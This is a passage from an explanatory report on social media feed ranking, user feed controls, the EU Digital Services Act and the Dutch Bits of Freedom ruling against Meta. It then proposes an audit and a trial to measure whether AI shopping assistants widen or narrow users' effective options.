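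In short surveys inside the feed, participants shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, while those shown more reported more of both. These emotional effects did not appear in the survey after the experiment. Neither reducing nor increasing hostile posts had a statistically significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no difference in their experience on X.

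The small change over a week is plausible evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party, especially since adding and removing these posts had opposite effects. It doesn't show how long the change lasts.

### Broader feeds and friendlier feeds

Piccardi and colleagues improved people's feelings towards the other side by moving hostile posts lower in the feed, where users could still reach them by scrolling. The change added no content from outside the feed. On Facebook in 2020, demoting like-minded sources showed users more content from opposing ones but did not measurably change their feelings. A redesign can therefore improve feelings or broaden the feed without doing both.

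Broader exposure may still affect feelings. The smallest change the Facebook researchers could rule out was nearly three times the estimate for Add News. Stray and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other side and polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The Facebook experiment would probably have missed effects of this size.

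Some of the new rankings could reduce aggregate diversity. Diverse Approval drew its posts from one pool for all users and favoured those likely to please both parties. If a platform used it for everyone, each person's feed might become more balanced, but millions might see the same few agreeable posts and hardly anyone might see a small group's sharper arguments. The experiment can't yet show whether anything like this happened. The researchers recorded 196 million items from participants' feeds, but had not analysed the text when they announced their results, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

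### Telling a feed what to show

Researchers chose the goals in these experiments, but users may have their own. Since 2022, Facebook has had buttons that let people ask for more or less of something. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced them as "Show more" and "Show less", and Meta later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested".

In October 2026 Meta announced Your Algorithm, a broader set of controls for Facebook. Users can add and manage topics, and after pressing one of two buttons they may get a follow-up question to answer in their own words. Large language models interpret the answers, and Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. Trattner (2026) reports in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Instagram has topic controls with the same name and that people on Threads can address the algorithm in a public post.

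Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, such as what people watch and react to, and the two can conflict. Suppose a feed scores each video by the predicted chance that a person will finish it, and subtracts 0.3 if they have asked for less of its topic. For someone who has asked for fewer disaster videos, one with a 50% chance scores 0.2, below a gardening video at 0.4. Then a flood happens nearby and the person watches several reports about it. The predicted chance for the next disaster video rises to 80%, so it scores 0.5 and ranks above the gardening video, even though the instruction still applies. If the system treated the instruction as a filter instead, it would keep excluding disaster videos however many flood reports the person watched.

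Meta has not published how it weighs what users write against how they behave, according to *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide by the marketing company Postoria. Users therefore can't tell how much behaviour would outweigh what they wrote. TikTok states that its topic controls do not remove a subject entirely.

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, argues that an explicit request to pause or remove a topic should hold for a stated period unless the user changes it, while softer requests to see less could still adapt to behaviour. The reason is that behaviour is ambiguous, since someone may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. There is also a case for letting explicit requests adapt, because people forget their settings and may want a topic again a year after excluding it in a bad week. A time limit deals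 with much of that problem.

### Feeds that users write themselves

On the social network Bluesky, anyone can build a feed and share it, so a feed can follow a user's instructions without also applying the company's ranking. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Princeton that builds such a feed from a written request. If someone asks for thoughtful posts by climate experts, a language model first proposes sources and rules for what to include or leave out. The software collects posts from those sources, and a language model scores each one against the rules. The user then decides how much relevance, recency and popularity affect the order. Users can inspect and edit every stage, and the system relies on what they have written instead of predicting what they will click.

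Fifteen Bluesky users tried building feeds from written instructions over several weeks. They found new material and filtered out irrelevant or unpleasant posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. Some enjoyed the work and others found it tiring, and their comments suggested combining written instructions with ordinary engagement-based ranking. The study shows that such feeds are workable, but it had so few participants and no comparison group that it can't show whether most people would see a wider range of posts.

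A written request can also narrow a feed, just as a one-sided query narrows search results. The system will follow the request more closely than a click-based feed would.

### How many people use such controls

There is little public data on how many people use feed controls. In the 2023 experiment on X, about a quarter of participants already used the chronological feed. *Serving the For You feed* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 72,000 people on Bluesky use a volunteer's "For You" feed. Bluesky has about a million daily users, so the feed reaches at most about 7% of them on a given day if its audience hasn't grown. The feed applies collaborative filtering to people's likes, so its users have chosen a different algorithm without writing any instructions.

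El Malki and colleagues note that tools requiring users to write their own rules have stayed niche. Bluesky is trying to make this easier with Attie, an app that builds feeds from written requests. Attie was invitation-only in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control*. MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* reports that many existing users disliked it.

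### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several ways to order content, users must be able to choose and switch between them directly and easily. Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, roughly those that at least 10% of the EU population visits each month. Each of their recommender systems must have at least one option that doesn't use profiling, meaning predictions about a person based on their data.

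Article 38 gives people an alternative to personalization but doesn't guarantee a wider selection. A chronological feed meets the requirement, but so could a list of the most popular posts. When Alibaba stopped using personal data for part of its audience, bestsellers dominated the home page. A chronological feed may not offer a much wider selection either, as in Meta's 2020 experiments.

Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Article 38 therefore applies to an AI assistant, though it isn't clear which parts of a chatbot's answer count as recommendations or whether using a user's stored memories counts as profiling.

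The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but its main actions so far have concerned other duties. It fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, a decision Musk is challenging with US support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In November 2026 it made Meta's promises to simplify reporting and appeals legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). It had preliminarily found in July that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalized recommendations. But Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, points out that the Commission had still not issued an official interpretation of what counts as an easily accessible choice of feed.

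### Bits of Freedom against Meta

A Dutch court was the first to rule on that question. In 2025, Facebook and Instagram already offered feeds without profiling, but people had trouble finding them, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved to another section. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025 and asked for an urgent ruling before the Dutch election on 29 October.

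On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached Articles 27 and 38. It ordered the company to keep a Dutch user's choice until the user changed it, and to make the unprofiled option easy to reach where it wasn't. It reasoned that someone who moves from one part of an app to another has not decided to go back to profiling, and that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue". If Meta didn't comply, it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

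The order came too late for the election. On 28 October the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, in effect accepting that two weeks was too short to make the changes. Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026, but about 4% of users were due to keep the old version until mid-March.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, issued on 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The judges rejected its complaint that a small downward arrow on Instagram was too obscure a way to reach the unprofiled feed. They did not consider whether Meta had removed useful functions from that feed, because the group had not made a formal claim about it.

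The ruling has limited value as a precedent. Both courts gave urgent, provisional judgments that apply only to Dutch users. By the time of the appeal, Meta had stopped contesting the finding that it broke the law, but it reserved the right to do so in full proceedings. It told Reuters that it was confident it complied with the Act. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law. Peers notes that EU case law has not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act against the largest platforms, and Meta maintains that the matter belongs to the Commission and other European regulators.

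In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now seemed to be following all the orders. Checking this had taken months because Meta introduced the changes in stages and showed different groups different versions of the same screen. When testers saw the old design, they couldn't easily tell whether they had found a bug, an experiment or a breach of the orders.

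### Why resets and defaults matter

Under the old design, Instagram's feed setting reset whenever the user reopened the app, so someone who opened it ten times a day would have had to select the unprofiled feed about 300 times a month to use it consistently. Few people would keep that up, and Meta's figures would then show little use of the feed. Low use of a setting that resets itself is weak evidence that people prefer personalization.

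The Dutch orders fixed the resets but did not change the default, so people who never open the menu still get the profiled feed. Even for those who switch, the old recommendations still shape some of what they see, because they continue to follow accounts they discovered in the ranked feed.

Instagram lets users reset their recommendations, but it starts personalizing again from whatever they do next, so an interest they wanted to leave behind can return. Trattner notes that neither Article 27 nor Article 38 requires platforms to offer a full reset. The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects.

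The Dutch orders allow a useful comparison, because users elsewhere in the EU still have the old design. If a much larger share of users in the Netherlands than in Belgium now use the unprofiled feed, the resets were keeping people from using it. If the shares are similar, most people either prefer the default or never think about it. Meta could check this with its own records. According to Fabbri, the Commission was seeking outside experts in August 2025 to find out how often people use such options.

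## How to measure whether an AI assistant widens or shrinks a user's options

Like Instagram's old feed settings, an AI assistant can leave a person with fewer usable options than exist. A measure of its effect should therefore count effective options, meaning those the user learns of, can obtain and would consider acceptable.

Suppose someone with wide feet wants waterproof walking boots for under £120. A suitable boot that they never hear of isn't an effective option. Neither is one that has sold out in their size, or one that turns out to be too narrow. Since an option has to meet all three conditions, the expected number of effective options is:

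E = Σ lᵢ · oᵢ · aᵢ

Here lᵢ is the chance that the person learns of option i, oᵢ is the chance that they can then obtain it, and aᵢ is the chance that they find it acceptable. A boot with a 50% chance of being noticed, an 80% chance of being in stock and a 50% chance of fitting counts as 0.2 effective options, so ten such boots count as two.

The economist Amartya Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, explained why access alone is not enough. Two people may own identical bicycles but differ greatly in their ability to get around if one is disabled. Similarly, a boot in a shop's catalogue adds no option for someone who lives where the shop doesn't deliver.

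Acceptability is harder to measure because an assistant can change what people find acceptable. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) imagines Jill, a graduate who preferred engineering but became a teacher. Society may have removed engineering from the list of suitable jobs, a village chief may have pressured her to want something else, or an official may have chosen for her. An assistant can likewise leave a product out, talk the user into another one or buy something without asking. Researchers need to record what people want before the assistant replies. If they ask only afterwards what people find acceptable, successful persuasion will look like a wider choice.

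### Ten search results and three recommendations

A user wants walking boots in a wide fitting and within a budget. A search for walking boots returns ten results, which get 30%, 20%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 2% of the user's attention. Only the fourth and eighth results meet both requirements. The user tells an assistant about both requirements, and it suggests three boots that meet them, which get 50%, 30% and 20% of the user's attention.

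| | Search | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Options listed | 10 | 3 |
| Effective number of options | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Suitable options | 2 | 3 |
| Effective number of suitable options | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Attention going to suitable options | 14% | 100% |

Search offers more on the first two measures and less on the other three. Someone who read only the first three search results would find nothing suitable, although the page looks more varied. But this result depends on the assistant being right. If it had misjudged the fitting of two of the boots it suggested, the user would have one suitable option from the assistant and two from search.

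The comparison changes again when researchers combine many users. If everyone who asks for walking boots gets the same three, the effective number across the whole audience is 2.8, compared with 7.4 if everyone saw the same page of search results. At least eight of the ten boots on that page would get no attention through the assistant, because at most two of them can be among its suggestions. If the assistant instead named a different three boots to each of ten equal groups of users, the effective number would be 28. Aggregate diversity therefore depends mostly on how much the short lists differ.

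### Counting options

In 1990 the economists Pattanaik and Xu gave simple counting a formal basis in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They wanted to rank menus, meaning sets of options, by how much freedom of choice they offer, and proposed three conditions:

- All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
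- If the same new option is added to two menus, or the same shared option is removed from both, their ranking stays the same.

The only ranking that meets all three conditions ranks menus by how many options they contain. A menu with only a boot and a menu with only a sandal offer equal freedom, and they still do after the same hat is added to both. Repeating this kind of step shows that all menus of the same size offer equal freedom, and the condition on two-option menus then places larger menus above smaller ones.

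Foster shows that the result comes mainly from treating all single-option menus as equal. When he replaces the other two conditions with weaker ones that few people would dispute, the ranking still depends only on the number of options, though extra options may stop mattering above some number. But treating all single-option menus as equal implies that a menu with only a boot two sizes too small offers as much freedom as a menu with only a boot that fits.

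Sen, by contrast, judged freedom by a person's ability to achieve things of value, so worthless options add nothing to it. By that standard, eight of the ten search results give the person with wide feet no extra freedom.

The usual approach in economics has the opposite weakness, because it values a menu only by its best option. An assistant that offered only the boot its user would have chosen anyway would get a perfect score. Sen objected that losing the unchosen options can reduce a person's freedom even if their choice stays the same.

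Counting only suitable options avoids both problems but doesn't reflect how much the options differ. Two colours of the same boot count as two options, as do a boot and a waterproof overshoe, which meet the user's need in different ways. Researchers have to decide how different two options must be to count separately, and should report results for more than one threshold.

### The value of keeping a choice open

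People often don't know exactly what they will want later. In 1979 the economist David Kreps used this to explain why someone might value a larger menu even though they will choose only one thing from it. Kenneth Arrow later attached probabilities to the possible preferences, according to Foster, which gives each menu A a value:

V(A) = Σ pₖ · max uₖ(x), for x in A

Here pₖ is the probability that the person will turn out to have preference k, and uₖ(x) is how much they would value option x with that preference. The formula finds the value of the best option on the menu under each possible preference and averages those values.

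Suppose the user has a 60% chance of walking mostly in summer and a 40% chance of walking mostly in winter. The fourth search result is a light boot, worth 10 points in summer and 4 in winter. The eighth is an insulated boot, worth 3 in summer and 9 in winter. The assistant's three suggestions are all light boots like the fourth result. The search page is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, and the assistant's list is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. The assistant's list has more suitable boots but leaves the user worse prepared for winter.

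The formula requires estimates of what people might want and how likely each preference is. Foster describes an alternative, effective freedom, that needs no probabilities. One menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, under every possible preference, its best option is at least as good as the other's best option. The search list ranks above the assistant's because the two are equally good in summer and the search list is better in winter. But if one of the assistant's boots were slightly better in summer than anything on the search list, neither list would rank above the other.

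Both methods also assume that people look through the whole menu and pick the best option for them. Adding a thousand boots can never lower a menu's value on either measure, even though it could easily stop someone from finding the insulated pair. Researchers should therefore apply these methods only to the options a person noticed.

### What a user could get the system to recommend

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, define reachability as an optimization problem for each user u and item i:

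minimize cost(r; rᵤ) over the allowed histories r, subject to i ∈ π(r)

A user's current ratings are rᵤ, r is a changed set of ratings, and π(r) is the list the system would recommend based on r. An item is reachable if any allowed change puts it on the list, and the difficulty of reaching it is measured by how far the user would have to depart from their existing or predicted ratings. Dean and colleagues define a user's recourse as the share of unseen items that the user can reach. An item is available if at least one possible user can reach it.

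A system that recommends only its top choice may make some items impossible to reach. Suppose a matrix-factorization model describes film C by numbers exactly halfway between those of films A and B. In the basic version of the method, C's score for every user is then the average of A's and B's scores, so it can never be higher than both. No change in anyone's ratings would put C first for a user who has seen neither A nor B.

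Dean and colleagues applied a quick test of availability to models trained on 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. With 16 numbers per film, only about 60% of the films passed for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% passed. The test can miss some reachable films, so the true shares may be higher. The films that failed tended to have fewer ratings and lower average scores, so this limit could reinforce popularity bias.

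Many systems choose partly at random, so whether an item is reachable becomes a matter of probability. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore calculate the highest probability of a recommendation that a user could achieve:

ρ*(u, i) = max P(i is recommended to u after action a), over the allowed actions a

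One measure compares the probability that a system recommends an item when the user tries to make it appear with the probability when the user does nothing special. This comparison separates the user's influence from chance. A system that picked films entirely at random would give every film some chance of appearing, but users could do nothing to change that chance.

Curmei and colleagues also used reachability to test whether users could overcome popularity bias. When users made no special effort, both models they tested recommended films with higher average ratings more often. When users did everything they could to reach each film, this correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.57 in the matrix-factorization model. It barely changed in a simpler model based on similar films (0.94 compared with 0.95), so users of that model could do little about the bias. When the researchers defined popularity by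 the number of ratings instead, they found no clear bias.

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) adds a measure called stability, which is how little one user's recommendations change when another user edits their own history. Making the system more random raised reachability but lowered stability, so users gained influence over their own recommendations, but other people potentially gained influence over those recommendations too.

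With an assistant, the user's main action is wording the request, so a product's reachability becomes the highest chance that any allowed wording gets it named. A measure that allowed any wording at all would count L.L.Bean jackets as easy to reach, because the models tested by Malthouse and colleagues usually named them when a request borrowed the company's marketing language. Reachability is therefore an upper limit on what people could find, and an audit should calculate it only from wordings that ordinary users would plausibly type.

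### Empowerment

Researchers who build assistive robots and software use a more general measure, called empowerment. It is the amount of influence that a person's actions can have on what happens later. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write it as:

𝓔(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), over all ways of choosing the actions A

The person's current situation is s, and S′ is the situation after a given number of steps. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much an observer would learn about the outcome from knowing the actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the person can bring about, so eight possible outcomes give three bits.

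Du and colleagues describe a robot that can open four doors for someone. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. Opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening B and C. Unlike a simple count of options, the measure therefore excludes those the person can't use and counts duplicates only once.

An assistant can also increase empowerment without knowing what the person wants. In one of Du and colleagues' simulations, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded by heavy blocks that an assistant could move. The person always reached their goal when the assistant maximized empowerment, but reached it in 55% of trials when the assistant tried to guess the goal from a short list that didn't include it. If the goal was on the list, both methods always succeeded, and guessing was faster, taking 2.6 steps on average compared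 with 4.8.

The original measure is hard to calculate outside small simulations. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a version called effective empowerment, based on how much information a person's actions give about future situations while the assistant is helping. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help people write code. They trained an assistant to complete code as long as the next part was predictable, then stop and let the programmer decide. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to a conventional assistant. Participants also accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

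Training an assistant to treat predictable steps as needing no decision suits routine code better than shopping. If most people buy the same brand of boot, the brand is predictable, so the assistant might choose it without asking. People with unusual needs would then have to notice the choice and reverse it.

Empowerment also counts influence over things that nobody cares about. An assistant with ten on-off settings for tone, colour and layout gives its user 1,024 possible outcomes, or ten bits of empowerment, without giving them any more products to choose from. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this problem can be severe. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant lets the person flip seven useless switches but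 blocks every goal, which gives nine bits of empowerment. The other freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the four goals with certainty, which gives only 3.7 bits. Ranking the assistants by empowerment would therefore favour the one that blocks every goal.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead. They estimate the probability C(g) that a person would achieve each possible goal g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay, and combine the results:

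power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The suggested value of ζ is 2, which squares each goal's probability of success and so gives more weight to goals that people can achieve reliably. The sum inside the logarithm is an effective number of achievable goals. Two goals that are certain to succeed count as two, while four goals with a 50% chance each count as 4 × 0.25 = 1. Of the general measures, this one comes closest to counting effective options, but its results depend on which goals the researchers include and how well they can predict what people would do.

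Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a measure that companies could calculate from usage records. It compares how often people achieve their goal with how often a typical outcome would satisfy a goal picked at random. Suppose there are ten possible goals, people achieve theirs in 80% of sessions, and each outcome satisfies one goal on average. The two rates are 80% and 10%, and the formula converts the gap into about 2.0 bits out of a possible 3.3. A system that always delivered the wrong thing would also produce a gap, so researchers have to check that the success rate is above chance. They also need to know what each person wanted, which ordinary click records don't show.

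### The audit

No single measure covers all three parts of an effective option, so a sound test would start with an audit of what the assistant offers, followed by a trial of what people do with it.

Auditors should list the suitable options for each request before running the assistant, so that its answers can't influence the list. For the walking boots, they could combine the catalogues of many shops, remove models that are over budget or out of stock, and have two people judge the rest against the user's requirements.

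Evaluators should then send each request many times in new sessions. If a particular boot appears in 5% of answers, there is about a 13% chance that it won't appear in 40 repeats. It takes 59 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Auditors should also reword the request without changing the need. A beginner might ask for "comfy boots that keep water out", while an experienced walker might specify a waterproof membrane and a wide last. If the assistant suggests fewer suitable boots for the beginner's wording, it is giving less choice to the people who most need advice.

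Testers should vary user profiles and memories one at a time, as in the YouTube experiments that gave several automated accounts the same viewing history. They could run each request with an empty memory, a relevant memory, an irrelevant memory, and another person's profile. If a user asks for boots, remembering that they have wide feet should bring in more suitable pairs, but remembering that they once bought a particular brand should not remove better boots from other makers.

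Auditors should send the same requests to a search engine and an online shop on the same day as a baseline. They can then report what share of all suitable options each system names, how much of its list is suitable, and how much the lists for different users overlap.

A random selection would be a poor baseline for variety. In the catalogue experiment by Matz and colleagues, random lists of films, books and podcasts were more varied than what people or AI agents chose. People narrow a catalogue whenever they choose by taste, so an assistant that matched the variety of a random list would probably be ignoring what its user wants.

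Some tests score how an assistant behaves rather than which options it offers. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) uses language models to simulate user requests and to score how well assistants' replies support human agency, for instance by asking clarifying questions. Asking a boot shopper about shoe width could lead to better suggestions, but a good score for asking doesn't show that the shopper ended up with more suitable boots.

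### The trial

An audit can't show which suggestions people notice or take seriously. To find that out, researchers need to recruit people who are about to make a real decision and randomly assign them to use an assistant, a search engine or both. Before they start, participants would write down their requirements and the options they already know. An assistant that names only options they listed hasn't given them any new ones, though it may have saved them time.

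During the task, researchers would record every option that appeared on the screen and ask participants which ones they seriously considered. They would need both records because the screen log wouldn't show which options participants considered and which they scrolled past, and participants forget some of what they saw.

After choosing, participants would see the full list of suitable options in random order and could exchange their choice at no cost. If 20% of the people who used the assistant switched to a boot they had not seen before, compared with 10% of those who used search, that would be direct evidence that the assistant had kept more people from something they preferred. A study with about 200 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 12% and 10% would take about 3,800 per group.

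People may also keep their first choice out of habit or because a long list is tiring. A fourth group could therefore see the full list from the start. If this group chose very different boots from the other groups, but few people in those groups switched, inertia would be a likely reason they kept their first choice. The order of the catalogue hardly mattered in the experiment by Matz and colleagues, which suggests that a full list can work as a benchmark when it is short enough to browse.

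The trial should last for months because some effects take time to appear. A buyer may not discover that a boot leaks until November. As the assistant stores more about a person, it may start to favour what they bought before. People might also stop looking elsewhere, so researchers should occasionally ask them to name, without help, the options they know. If assistant users could name fewer brands than search users after six months, they would have become more dependent on the assistant's list.

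Pooling the choices within each group would show the effect on aggregate diversity, as long as the groups are the same size. The trial would still miss changes in supply, such as makers going out of business because a widely used assistant never named them.

### Why results need to be reported by group

Audits of job advertising show how an average across users can hide narrowing for some groups. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job adverts on Facebook with the same target audience each time. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Because the targeting was the same, the differences came from how Facebook delivered the adverts.

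Suppose the lumber and cashier adverts each get 1,000 views, split between men and women in those proportions:

| | Lumber adverts | Cashier adverts | Effective number of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 900 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Women | 100 | 850 | 1.4 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

The audience as a whole sees the two jobs equally often, and the pooled figure is as high as it can be. But each group mostly sees one type of job. An audit that reported only the bottom row would find no narrowing.

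A difference between groups may also reflect their qualifications or interests. To separate these from the algorithm's effect, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann compared adverts for jobs with similar requirements in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, which had more women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advert than for the Instacart one, while LinkedIn showed no such difference. Auditors can test an assistant in the same way, using two users with identical qualifications and requirements but different names, ages or home towns. If the assistant tells one of them about fewer suitable jobs, their qualifications and requirements can't explain the difference.

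The trial needs enough people from each user group to make such comparisons. If 5% of a 2,000-person sample has a disability that affects which products they can use, each of three trial conditions would include only about 33 of them. Researchers would have to deliberately recruit more, since they could learn little about these users' options from an average over everyone else.

An assistant can also affect people who don't use it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helped one person in a space shared with a bystander. Depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the bystander lost power over their surroundings in 27% to 96% of the environments. The environments were simple grids, so the percentages don't carry over to real life, but the same mechanism operates when an assistant books restaurant tables the moment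 they become available and leaves fewer for people who phone. For scarce goods such as tables, flats and medical appointments, a trial should also measure what non-users can still get.

### Which parts researchers have already done

Researchers have tried many parts of this test separately:

| Part of the test | Closest work so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests | Malthouse and colleagues sent each simple request 40 times to six models | Web search and the apps people use |
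| Reworded requests | Malthouse and colleagues sent 100 detailed requests twice to each model | Different wordings of the same need |
| Profiles and memory | Tan and colleagues tested five memory systems; Wang and colleagues used 50 invented profiles | Real users with months of stored memories |
| Independent list of suitable options | Malthouse and colleagues listed competing brands, mainly from market data | A list matched to each user's needs |
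| Assistant compared with search | Zac and Gal had people buy clothes with a chatbot or with ordinary search | Assistant, search and both in one trial |
| Options considered | *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* measured whether people considered new alternatives | The same for products and services, with search as a baseline |
| Full list shown | Matz and colleagues let people choose from whole catalogues | The full list after an assisted choice, with a free exchange |
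| Months of follow-up | The German news experiment lasted five months, but tested a ranking algorithm | Any long trial of an assistant's effect on options |

The most important gap in the audit is the lack of an independent list of options. Malthouse and colleagues added some brands to their list because the models had named them in trial runs, and they didn't judge which brands suited a particular person. Wang and colleagues judged suitability, but only for options that at least one model had suggested. They therefore couldn't count an option as missing if every model overlooked it, even though users are least likely to notice that kind of loss.

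Nobody appears to have run the full trial. It would cost far more than an audit, and the assistant might change several times before the trial ended. Researchers could partly account for those changes by repeating the audit after each update and, if the developer agreed, keeping one group on a fixed version of the model. The audit needs no permission beyond ordinary access to the assistant, and most of its methods already exist.
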